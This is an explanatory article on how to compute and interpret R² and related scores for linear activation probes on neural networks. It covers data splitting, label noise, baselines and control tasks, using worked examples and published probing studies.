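# Interpreting R² scores from activation probes: what a score means and what it does not show about model use

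## Activation probes and the R² formula

An activation probe is a small statistical model that predicts a property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing that input. Researchers use probes to find out what information a trained network carries and at which stage of processing it appears. When the property is a number, such as a date, a latitude or the pitch of a voice, they usually report the probe's success as R², the coefficient of determination. The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). That paper fitted simple classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, which take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice back slightly further, to two 2015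 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

Suppose a model processes recordings of several thousand interviews. A researcher saves the model's internal numbers, fits a probe that predicts each speaker's age from them, and reports an R² of 0.8. To interpret this score, readers need to know how people make probes and how R² is calculated. Readers tend to draw conclusions from such scores that neither the probe nor the arithmetic supports, for instance that the model treats older speakers differently.

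### Tokens, layers and states

Most networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and can be short slices of sound in audio. The network turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token's vector, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to that vector. *VISIT* (2023), a study of how information moves through such models, describes this running total as a stream that every layer reads from and writes to. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a state, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a probability for each possible next token.

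Even a short recording produces many states. Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, fed recorded English sentences to Gemma-4-12B, a Google model that accepts raw sound. Gemma makes one token from each 40-millisecond slice of sound. It has 48 layers, so each token has 49 states, counting the starting vector, and each state holds 3,840 numbers. One minute of an interview therefore produces 1,500 tokens and 73,500 states.

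A researcher therefore has to choose which states to probe. Pitch changes from moment to moment, so Rahul and colleagues paired each voiced 40-millisecond token with its own pitch value. For properties of a whole sentence, such as who is speaking, they averaged the states over all the sentence's tokens. An age probe could do the same. In text, researchers usually probe the last token of the relevant phrase, by which point the model has processed the whole phrase. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) uses the state at the last token of each place name or event.

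### Fitting a linear probe

The network is frozen, so its weights do not change, and nothing the probe computes is fed back into it. For the interviews, the researcher runs every recording through the model, saves the states at one layer, and labels each state with the speaker's true age. Age is the attribute, the property that the probe has to predict. The researcher then fits the probe on some of the speakers and scores it on the rest. A full study repeats this with a new probe at each layer.

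Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the state by a weight and add up the results with a constant:

ŷ = w·h + b

Here h is the state, w the list of weights, b the constant and ŷ (read "y hat") the predicted age. A probe on a Gemma state has 3,840 weights and one constant. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible states, called the probe direction. Moving a state along this direction raises the predicted age, and moving it at right angles to the direction doesn't change the prediction.

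Ordinary least squares chooses the weights and the constant that make the total squared error on the training examples as small as possible:

minimise Σ(y − ŷ)²

If the rows of a matrix A are the states, y holds the labels, and both have had their means subtracted, the solution is w = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀy. This formula fails when a state holds more numbers than there are training examples, because AᵀA then has no inverse. With a thousand speakers and 3,840 numbers per state, infinitely many sets of weights typically reproduce the training ages exactly, and most of them would predict a new speaker's age poorly.

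Ridge regression deals with this by charging for large weights:

minimise Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖²

The term ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how strongly they are penalized, so a larger weight must reduce the error enough to offset its penalty. The solution becomes w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, and it exists for any λ above zero. Suppose each state h is a single number, with Σhy = 20 and Σh² = 10. Least squares gives a weight of 20/10 = 2, while ridge with λ = 10 gives 20/(10 + 10) = 1. *Linear Models*, a guide for the software library scikit-learn, states that a larger penalty shrinks the weights more. With a very large penalty, the weights are close to zero and the probe predicts nearly the mean age for everyone.

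Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge probes of this kind and chose λ by repeatedly leaving out one training example and checking the prediction for it. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) describes a similar method for numerals in text, except that λ is fixed at 1 and the probe predicts the logarithm of the number. On a logarithmic scale, mistaking 10 for 20 is as large an error as mistaking 1,000 for 2,000, so an R² for logarithms can differ substantially from an R² for the numbers themselves.

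### From errors to R²

R² compares the probe's squared error with the squared error of a much cruder predictor, one that ignores the state and always answers with the mean label ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Take four examples with labels 10, 20, 30 and 40, whose mean is 25, and a probe that predicts 12, 18, 33 and 37.

| Label y | Prediction ŷ | Probe's squared error (y − ŷ)² | Mean's squared error (y − ȳ)² |
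|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 4 | 225 |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 25 |
| 30 | 33 | 9 | 25 |
| 40 | 37 | 9 | 225 |
| Total | | 26 | 500 |

The ratio is 26/500 = 0.052, so R² = 0.948. The probe's squared error is almost 95% lower than the squared error from predicting 25 every time.

A score of 1 means that every prediction is exact, a score of 0 means that the probe does no better than predicting the mean, and a negative score means that it does worse. In textbook regression, R² runs from 0 to 1 because it is computed on the examples used for fitting. Least squares cannot do worse than the mean on those examples, since it could set its weights to zero and predict the mean, but it can do worse on new examples. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines the score on new data by comparing the fitted predictor with the mean, which gives a score with no lower limit.

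Published R² scores cover much of this range. In Gemma, the score for the logarithm of pitch was −0.02 on the starting vectors, meaning the probe recovered nothing useful from them. The score rose to 0.93 four layers later and fell to 0.24 by the last layer. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) reports 0.91 for birth years in the language model Llama 2 13B. The labels were the years the model gave when asked, right or wrong, so the 0.91 measures how well the state predicts the model's answer. Interpreting any R² requires knowing which labels were used.

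Scores near 1 also sound more precise than they are. Because the formula works with squares, the typical error in the attribute's own units follows from a square root:

typical error = √(1 − R²) × standard deviation of the labels

A probe's typical error, measured as root-mean-square error, is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation, which is the typical error from always guessing the mean. At R² = 0.9, the probe's typical error is √0.1, or about 0.32 standard deviations. For the interviews, R² = 0.8 gives about 0.45 standard deviations. If the speakers' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the probe's typical error is 6.7 years, compared with 15 years for guessing the mean. The probe reduces the squared error by 80% but the typical error by only 55%. Reducing the typical error to 1.5 years would require an R² of 0.99.

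Studies of age often report the mean absolute error, the average miss in years, which cannot be converted into R² without more information about the individual errors. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes predicting the ages of 300 commenters from a sample of the numbers a language model held after processing their comments. The average miss was 6.56 years, against 11.30 for a constant guess. This 42% reduction does not mean that R² is 0.42, because R² uses squared errors, which give large misses more weight. *Enhancing Dialogue Annotation with Speaker Characteristics Leveraging a Frozen LLM*, a 2025 paper on speech, reports an average miss of 2.54 years for a simple linear model on features from WavLM, a frozen speech network, and 5.95 years with features from Whisper, another network. The spread of ages also matters, since an average miss of 2.54 years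 would be impressive among speakers aged 20 to 80 but much less so among university students.

### Accuracy and AUC

Many attributes are categorical, such as whether a statement is true, which of several speakers is talking, or whether an answer will be correct. Researchers seldom use R² to score probes for these attributes, and two other scores are common.

Accuracy is the share of examples the probe classifies correctly. The area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC) applies to yes/no attributes for which the probe gives a graded score. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" example scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" example, so guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1.

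The four examples above show that R², accuracy and AUC can differ widely. If labels over 25 count as "high" and the rest as "low", the predictions 12, 18, 33 and 37 all fall on the correct side of the cutoff, so accuracy and AUC are both 1, while R² is 0.948. Adding 20 to every prediction gives 32, 38, 53 and 57. The order is unchanged, so AUC is still 1. Accuracy drops to 0.5 because all four predictions are now above 25, and R² falls to −2.25. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions and accuracy only on which side of the cutoff each one falls, whereas R² depends on the distance between each prediction and its label.

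Accuracy is also hard to interpret because its baseline depends on the mix of categories. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a probe had to predict whether the model's eventual answer would be correct, using the states over the question and the first 48 tokens of the reply. Of 412 replies that had not yet stated an answer, 45 ended up wrong. A rule that always predicts "correct" would therefore be 89% accurate without any access to the model. The same rule has an AUC of 0.5, compared with 0.758 for the probe and 0.515 for a comparison probe that used surface features of the reply.

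With more than two categories, some researchers prefer macro-F1, which averages the scores for each category so that good results on common categories cannot hide poor results on rare ones. Rahul and colleagues used it for speech sounds. They limited their main probe to tokens consisting mostly of a single sound. At its best layer, the probe scored 0.646 across 57 sounds, while always naming the most common sound would have scored 0.003. For speaker identity they used accuracy, which peaked at 99.7% against a chance level of 0.2%.

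None of these scores shows by itself that the model's processing was needed to recover the information. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that had read a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that used only the wording of the conversations, without a language model, did almost as well.

### Three questions about a score

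The interviews are recorded input, which means that someone produced them beforehand and the model's outputs did not affect what it processed. Text, video frames and the moves of finished games can all be recorded input. In the model's own generation, by contrast, its outputs become its next inputs, as when a chatbot writes a reply word by word. Researchers can use a probe in either setting.

An R² of 0.8 on the interviews is evidence about whether a speaker's age can be read from the model's activations. If the score comes from new speakers and beats sensible baselines, a linear function of the activations during a recording can recover much of the variation in age.

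A probe's R² score does not show whether the model's computation depends on the attribute. Researchers add the probe, and the model's later layers may not use the pattern it finds. Belinkov points out that the network and the probe are trained separately, so the probe's score may reveal a correlation between the states and the attribute, but not whether the network uses the attribute in its predictions. Heinzerling and Inui likewise treated their score of 0.91 as correlational. They then edited the states and observed the model's answers, which is the kind of test needed to find out whether the model uses the attribute.

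Whether the attribute affects what the model generates is a separate question. A model might represent a speaker's age while transcribing an interview, and even depend on it for the transcription, without the age affecting the replies the model writes in its own conversations. Rahul and colleagues limit their claims to what their data can support. They describe their scores, including the 0.93 for pitch, as a map of what a linear probe can recover from recorded speech, and leave to future work whether any of it affects what Gemma generates.

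## How the data and the fit change an R² score

The interview probe's R² of 0.8 depends on the speakers, the age labels and the fitting procedure as well as on the network. Without changing the network, a researcher could lower the score to 0.3 by testing on speakers of similar ages, or raise it to 0.95 by using the same speakers for both fitting and testing.

### Fitting noise

Least squares finds patterns even in random numbers. Suppose someone replaces each state with 4,096 random numbers that have nothing to do with the speaker, and fits a probe to the ages of 8,000 speakers. With p predictors and n examples, the expected R² on those same speakers is

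p/(n − 1) = 4,096/7,999 ≈ 0.51

*Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination* (Soch, 2025) proves this result for normally distributed labels. Once the mean is subtracted, 8,000 labels can vary in 7,999 independent directions, and each predictor lets least squares match the labels exactly along one more direction. Random labels vary equally in every direction on average, so a probe with 4,096 predictors can be expected to match 4,096/7,999 of their squared variation. With 7,999 predictors, it would match the labels exactly and R² would be 1.

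The 0.51 is typical for random datasets of this size, almost all of which would score between 0.49 and 0.54. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that R² follows a beta distribution when no predictor is related to the target. For this case, the formula in Soch's companion proof, *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis* (2025), gives a standard deviation of about 0.008.

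On new speakers, the same probe would do much worse than guessing the mean. If the random numbers are independent and normally distributed, the probe's expected squared error is about 2.05 times the variance of the ages, which makes R² about −1.05. The variance of the ages accounts for roughly half of that error, and the weights the probe learned from noise account for the rest.

A ridge penalty reduces the inflation of in-sample R² by irrelevant predictors. *ExplainIt!* (2019), a paper on diagnosing faults in computer systems, simulated 1,000 examples with 500 irrelevant predictors. Least squares would be expected to give an in-sample R² of 0.50 on such data, but ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty gave scores that tended towards zero. With a very small penalty, ridge behaves almost like least squares, so an in-sample score remains hard to interpret. In *Establishment of Best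 Practices for Evidence for Prediction* (2020), a review of brain-imaging research, Poldrack, Huckins and Varoquaux advise against offering in-sample fit as evidence of prediction.

### Scoring on held-out examples

Held-out R² uses only examples that were not used to fit the probe. A researcher with plenty of data can set aside a fifth of the speakers for testing. If data is limited, cross-validation uses it more efficiently. The researcher divides the speakers into, say, ten groups called folds, fits the probe on nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats this until every speaker has a prediction from a probe fitted without them.

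The researcher then has to combine ten sets of errors. In simulations, Hawinkel and colleagues found that summing all the squared errors before computing a single R² gave an unbiased estimate. Computing R² within each fold, using that fold's own mean, and then averaging gave scores that were far too low in small samples. This can happen when the labels in some folds lie close together. Suppose two folds have the same mean label, and the probe's squared errors total 40 in each. If the labels' squared deviations total 400 in one fold and 20 in the other, the two R² scores are 0.9 and −1. Their average is −0.05, while the pooled score is 1 − 80/420 = 0.81.

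A drop from in-sample to held-out R² can therefore have more than one cause. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, discusses a paper that compared the two scores at 15 sites of the Many Labs project in psychology. The median R² was 0.051 in-sample and −0.128 under cross-validation. Data Colada questions the paper's explanation that overfitting caused the difference, partly because most of the cross-validated scores were negative.

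Studies also differ in which mean they use as the baseline. Hawinkel and colleagues use the mean of the examples available for fitting. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026), a paper on forecasting investment, uses the mean of the test period, so its score measures variance explained within that period rather than improvement over a baseline from the training data. The test mean is harder to beat because no other constant has a smaller squared error on the test labels. In the earlier four-label example, replacing the test mean of 25 with a training mean of 35 would raise the denominator from 500 to 900 and the score from 0.948 to 0.971.

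### Examples that are not independent

Held-out testing fails when the test examples are near-copies of the training examples. A one-minute interview gives Gemma 1,500 tokens, all with the same age label. If a researcher shuffles the tokens from all interviews and sets aside a fifth for testing, almost every test token comes from a speaker whose other tokens were used to fit the probe. The probe can then score well by recognizing the voice and outputting that speaker's age. This risk is realistic, since Rahul and colleagues could identify speakers almost perfectly from Gemma's states.

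Splitting by speaker avoids this problem by keeping all of a person's tokens in either the training set or the test set. Text similarly needs to be split by transcript, because sentences from one transcript share names, topics and phrasing. If several transcripts come from the same programme or website, the researcher may need to split by source. Raamana, in course slides on cross-validation for brain imaging, recommends making the training and test sets as independent as possible and lists leaving out whole blocks or tasks among the options.

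Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) took this precaution with the main dataset for their study of moral concepts in language models, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. Some of the human annotations had several moral labels and were separated into several records. The team split the data before this separation, so all records from one annotation stayed in the same split.

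Dependence also makes a dataset look larger than it is. One hundred one-minute interviews provide 150,000 tokens but only 100 ages. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this: with m examples per group and a correlation of ρ between examples in the same group, n examples are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If the probe's errors on two tokens from the same speaker have a correlation of 0.5, the 150,000 tokens are worth about 200.

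How to split the data also depends on the claim. A probe tested on new recordings of speakers in its training data may be adequate for tracking those speakers, but that test provides no evidence about how well it works on other speakers. Similarly, a claim about countries outside the training data requires holding out whole countries.

### Choosing the layer and the penalty

A probe study usually involves many more fits than the paper reports. Gemma has 49 states per token, so trying ten values of the ridge penalty λ on each produces 490 probes. If the researcher scores all of them on the test speakers and reports the best score, that score will tend to be too high, because it is partly due to chance.

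Suppose the true R² is 0.50 at all 49 layers, and sampling error in the test set gives each measured score a standard deviation of 0.05. If these errors were independent, the highest of the 49 scores would average about 0.61, which is 2.24 standard deviations above the true value. In practice, every layer is scored on the same speakers, so the errors tend to rise and fall together and the highest score is inflated by less.

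A three-way split avoids the problem. The researcher fits the weights on training speakers, chooses the layer and λ on validation speakers, and uses the test speakers only once, to score the chosen probe. Poldrack and colleagues extend this separation to every operation applied to the data. For example, using the full dataset to pick the 100 dimensions most correlated with age would leak information about the test speakers into the probe before fitting began.

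Li, Teng and colleagues fitted linear probes at every layer of 23 language models to predict human ratings of everyday actions on ten moral categories. Their headline score, an R² of 0.26 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is the highest across layers. The paper describes splitting 16,135 actions 80/20 into training and test sets, with no third set for choosing the layer. Choosing the layer by its test score can inflate that score, though probably only slightly with more than 3,000 test actions. Inflation would make the ratings seem easier to recover from the models' activations, so it does not undermine the paper's conclusion that they are only weakly recoverable.

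### The spread of the labels

A probe can keep the same accuracy in years and receive a very different R² when the ages are more or less spread out. Suppose its typical error is 5 years:

| Standard deviation of ages | R² |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 − 25/400 = 0.94 |
| 6 years | 1 − 25/36 = 0.31 |

The first row could describe a sample of the general public and the second a sample of young professionals. Someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that the network represents age much better in one population than in the other. In *Comparing and scaling fMRI features for brain-behavior prediction*, brain scans failed to predict how quickly people process information, and the paper suggests that its participants, aged 22 to 37, may have varied too little.

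A wide spread in the data can make an R² score misleadingly high. For example, if half the recordings are of children averaging 10 years old and half are of adults averaging 50, with a standard deviation of 5 years within each group, the total variance is 400 + 25 = 425. A probe that predicts 10 for every child and 50 for every adult scores 1 − 25/425 = 0.94, but its R² within either group is zero. Comparing scores across datasets therefore requires the typical error in the units of the measured quantity and, where the data contain obvious groups, the score within each group.

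### Errors in the labels

Suppose nobody recorded the speakers' birth dates, so a listener estimated each age by ear. Every label is then the true age plus the listener's error, and even a probe that recovered the true age perfectly would miss each label by that error. If the errors are random and unrelated to the true ages, the best expected score is

maximum R² = 1 − (variance of the label errors / variance of the labels)

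This quantity is the reliability of the labels, the share of their variance that reflects real differences between speakers. Li, Zrimec and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise*, derived the limit and applied it to predictions of the temperature at which enzymes work best. The measurements had a standard deviation of 16.32 °C and their errors had a standard deviation of 7.84 °C, which gives a maximum R² of 0.77. The best model first reached 0.42, or 55% of that maximum. Adding each organism's growth temperature raised the score to 0.56, on the smaller set of enzymes for which that temperature was known.

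A researcher can estimate reliability for the interviews by asking two listeners to judge every speaker independently. If the listeners' errors are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between their estimates equals the reliability. If the correlation is 0.8, the limit on R² is also 0.8. Averaging the estimates of four such listeners would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise the limit to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05) = 0.94.

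Comparing a probe with agreement between people can also make it look better than it is. If one listener's estimates serve as predictions of the other's, both listeners' errors count, and R² is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. A probe could score 0.7, higher than the second listener but below the 0.8 that perfect knowledge of age would give. Earlier researchers had proposed the R² between two people's estimates as the upper bound for any model, but Li, Zrimec and colleagues found that some models in their simulations exceeded it.

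The limit applies when the errors in the labels are random. If listeners consistently judge smokers to be older than they are, a probe can learn to make the same mistake, which raises its R². The limit is also an average, so the score on a particular test set can be slightly above it.

Label noise also affects the moral-judgement result. Li, Teng and colleagues kept only entries judged by a single worker, so some of the variation their probes missed is probably disagreement between people, which no probe could recover from a model's states. Their score of 0.26 is therefore weaker evidence of a gap in what the models represent than it first appears.

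### Squared correlation

Some papers use "R²" for the squared correlation between predictions and labels (r²). According to *The Pitfalls of R-squared*, a guide to the statistical software package kvr2, Kvålseth's 1985 paper *Cautionary Note about R²* classified eight formulas for R². These formulas agree for ordinary linear regression with a constant but can differ greatly for other fits.

For probes, "elsewhere" includes every held-out test. The relationship between the two scores on any set of examples is

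R² = r² − (r − s_ŷ/s_y)² − ((m_ŷ − ȳ)/s_y)²

where s_ŷ and s_y are the standard deviations of the predictions and the labels, and m_ŷ is the mean prediction. The second term penalizes predictions with the wrong spread, and the third penalizes predictions that are too high or too low on average. Least squares makes both terms zero on the examples used for fitting, but nothing guarantees this on new ones. Since both terms are subtracted, r² can never be lower than R².

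In the four-example calculation, r² is 0.951, barely above R². Adding 20 to every prediction lowers R² to −2.25 but leaves r² unchanged. The whole drop in R² comes from the third term, which grows from zero to 400/125 = 3.2.

Predictions with the wrong spread can also lower R². *Current Status and Future Opportunities in Modeling Clinical Characteristics of Multiple Sclerosis* gives a hypothetical example in which patients' disability scores range from 0 to 10, and a model's predictions rise with them in a perfect straight line but range only from 4 to 6. The correlation is 1. If the true scores average 5, R² is 0.36, because each prediction is only a fifth as far from the average as the patient's true score.

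Poldrack and colleagues recommend computing R² from sums of squares rather than by squaring a correlation. Correlation is still useful in probing. If a probe for speaker age is fitted on studio recordings and has a high r² but a low R² on telephone calls, its predictions still track age and may only need a new constant and scale. Reporting both scores, clearly labeled, lets readers see this.

### Averaging over several attributes

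A single score sometimes covers several properties. Suppose a probe predicts ten properties of each speaker, with an R² of 0.9 for nine and −0.5 for the tenth. The average is 0.76, and a reader who sees only that average can't tell that one of the predictions is worse than a constant guess.

Pooling the squared errors works well across folds, where every error concerns the same attribute, but when attributes have different scales it can hide a failure on one of them. For example, if one attribute has a variance of 100 and a mean squared error of 10, and another has a variance of 1 and a mean squared error of 1.5, their R² scores are 0.9 and −0.5, but the pooled score is 1 − 11.5/101 = 0.89.

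Separate scores for each category are more informative than an average. The 0.26 in the study of moral judgements is an average over ten categories. The easiest pair to predict, care and harm, reached 0.34 in the same model, and vices were generally easier to predict than virtues.

### Uncertainty

An R² from a modest number of speakers can be imprecise. Hawinkel and colleagues predicted traits of 62 rapeseed plants from the activity of 5,000 genes, about as many predictors as a typical probe has. The R² for leaf width was 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.86. For the number of seeds it was 0.42, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.82. The R² for leaf width in maize was 0.49, and the difference from the rapeseed score was not statistically significant. Hawinkel and colleagues caution against reading much into small differences between such scores.

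Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval for a probe's R². From 200 test speakers, the researcher draws 200 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all of each drawn speaker's examples. The researcher computes R² from the saved predictions, repeats the draw a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Drawing individual tokens instead would treat 1,500 tokens from one speaker as independent evidence and make the interval much too narrow. To compare two layers, the researcher can score both on each draw and record the difference, since much of the sampling variation affects both layers equally.

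This interval reflects chance in which speakers were chosen for testing, but not in which were chosen for training. Accounting for both requires refitting the probe on each resampled dataset, with all copies of a speaker kept on the same side of the split. Neither method is reliable with only a few speakers.

### What to report with an R²

A reader can interpret an R² only if the report states the formula, how the data were split, how the layer and penalty were chosen, where the labels came from and how widely they vary, the error in real units, and the uncertainty. All of this fits into a few sentences. For the interviews, a report might state:

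"We fitted ridge probes on 600 speakers, chose the layer and penalty on another 200, and tested once on a final 200, with no speaker in more than one group. Ages came from birth dates and had a standard deviation of 15 years in the test group. We computed R² from sums of squares, with the test mean as the baseline. It was 0.80 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.84, from resampling speakers), and the typical error was 6.7 years. We separately list scores for every layer, for shuffled labels and for a probe on the raw audio."

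## What a score says about the information in a state

Even if the interview study follows all of this advice and its score of 0.8 is statistically sound, we still don't know how much the model contributed, because the recordings already contain the speakers' voices and the probe has thousands of weights to fit.

### The input sets the limit

The network computes its states from the recording by a fixed procedure, so the states can't contain any clue to a speaker's age that the recording lacks. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, I(Y; X), which is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For any attribute Y,

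I(Y; state) ≤ I(Y; input)

Mutual information assumes an ideal reader with unlimited knowledge and computing power. By this measure, a famous person's name already contains their birth year, because the name identifies the person and the ideal reader knows the year.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the inequality to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. The vectors and the sentence then contain the same information about grammar, so we would learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about BERT.

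A network can make information easier to read. In Gemma, linear probes could read pitch after four layers but not from the starting vectors. Gemma computes the later states from those vectors, so the starting vectors already contained the information in a less readable form.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a measure. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. An ideal reader could decrypt them, so their mutual information with the sender's plans is high, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family V of allowed predictors and ask how much X helps the best of them:

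I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Each predictor gives a probability distribution for Y, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve when given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty without X. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V equals mutual information.

For a linear probe, usable information is R² in different units. Let V contain the linear probes, and let each one answer with a bell curve centered on its prediction ŷ, with a variance fixed at ½. The penalty is then (y − ŷ)² plus a constant. Without the state, the best answer is the mean, and the average penalty is the variance of Y plus the constant. With the state, it is the best probe's mean squared error plus the same constant. Subtracting gives

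I_V = Var(Y) − mean squared error = R² × Var(Y)

If the ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, their variance is 225, and an R² of 0.8 corresponds to usable information of 180. R² is therefore the share of the labels' variance that a linear probe can account for. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a network processes its input, just as decrypting a message makes it more useful.

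Researchers still use the framework. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare networks, and includes a version that measures only the information a state adds beyond some other variable. For the interviews, that variable could be average pitch. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) adopts the measure because it puts many kinds of comparison on one scale, in bits.

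### Counting the effort

Two layers can reach the same R² even though the probe needs far more data at one of them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that accounts for this difference. The score is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver, when both have the states but only the sender has the labels.

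In one version, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression. Both sides then fit the same probe to those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They refit the probe on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. If there are K categories and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | its states, the current probe)

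A probe that predicts well after a few examples produces a short message. A second version also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, so it favors simple probes directly. The two versions gave similar results.

Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a 2018 language model, once with the words' real part-of-speech tags and once with a random tag for each word. On ELMo's first layer, ordinary probes were 97.5% accurate on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, a fairly small difference. The description lengths were 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones.

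The formula is for categories, but a learning curve gives similar information when the target is a number. The researcher fits age probes on 50, 100, 200 and 400 speakers and scores them all on the same test speakers. If one layer reaches an R² of 0.75 with 50 speakers and another needs 400, age is easier to read from the layer that needs 50, even if both eventually reach 0.8. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information in a way that accounts for limited data. Its measure, like usable information, does not obey the data-processing inequality.

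### Control tasks and shuffled labels

The random tags come from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They called this a control task and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

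| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally good at the real task. But the neural network is almost as good at memorizing arbitrary tags as it is at the real task, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo's states are organized by part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalize a probe for memorizing words, since that is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a different problem with control tasks. Accuracy on the random tags fell substantially when the probes were applied to an untrained model, so it depends on how clearly the states identify each word as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize. Control tasks remain in use, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) constructs one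 with random tags for part-of-speech tagging.

For numerical attributes, researchers can shuffle the labels, refit the probe and compare the scores. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, did this for 58 properties of words, such as how concrete they are or how pleasant people find them, in ten language models. They fitted ridge probes by cross-validation on samples of 4,000 words and subtracted the R² for shuffled labels from the R² for the real ones.

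Subtracting the shuffled score can mislead because a negative shuffled score raises the result. The shuffled scores ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, as expected of probes fitted to noise. A real R² of 0.50 and a shuffled R² of −0.30 would give a selectivity of 0.80. The choice of score also affected which layers looked best. In the five encoder models, which process a whole text at once as BERT does, the last fifth of the layers contained 30% of the best layers by R² but only 7% by selectivity.

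Shuffling also tests something different from Hewitt and Liang's control task. Their test sentences repeated many words from the training sentences, so the probe could use memorized tags. Tikhomirova and Wulff tested on words that the probe had not seen, where memorizing shuffled labels can't help. Their shuffled score is mainly a check on the procedure. In the interview study, the researcher could label all of each speaker's tokens with another speaker's age. If the held-out R² is then well above zero, some speakers are probably in both the training and the test set. Reporting this score next to the real one is clearer than subtracting it.

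### Untrained networks and raw inputs

An untrained network has the same design as the trained one but random weights. It still passes its input along, mixed in thousands of random ways, and a probe can often find useful mixtures among them. If age has an R² of 0.75 in an untrained copy of the model and 0.8 in the trained one, training did little to make age readable. This baseline therefore tests whether the network's design and the probe are enough to produce the score. Voita and Titov warn that probe accuracy is often similar for trained and untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang cite 2018 experiments by Zhang and Bowman in which the difference became clearer when the probe had fewer training examples.

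An input-only baseline is a probe fitted to features of the input instead of the network's states. For speech, these can be simple measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness. For text, they can be word counts or static word vectors, which represent a word identically in every sentence. Static vectors are also a natural baseline for probes that predict map locations or dates. If the probe on the states scores much higher than the baseline, the attribute was easier to read from the states than from the input. Static vectors are also learned from text, so beating them shows only that the network's use of context helped.

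Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with static fastText vectors. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT's vectors reduced it to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText's vectors reduced it to 0.39. The BERT probe did better in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%. A high score for parts of speech is therefore poor evidence that BERT analyzes sentences, since most words have the same part of speech in nearly every context.

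### Attributes that vary together

A probe can beat all of these baselines and still detect something other than the labeled attribute. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B, a language model from Alibaba. They took 250 questions from each of three collections, one for deduction (applying rules), one for induction (generalizing from examples) and one for abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

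The collections also differ in vocabulary, subject and layout. For instance, the abduction questions have two possible answers, while the others have four. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the states from the source collection, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted these predictions from the states and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe was about 33.5% accurate, and chance is 33.3%.

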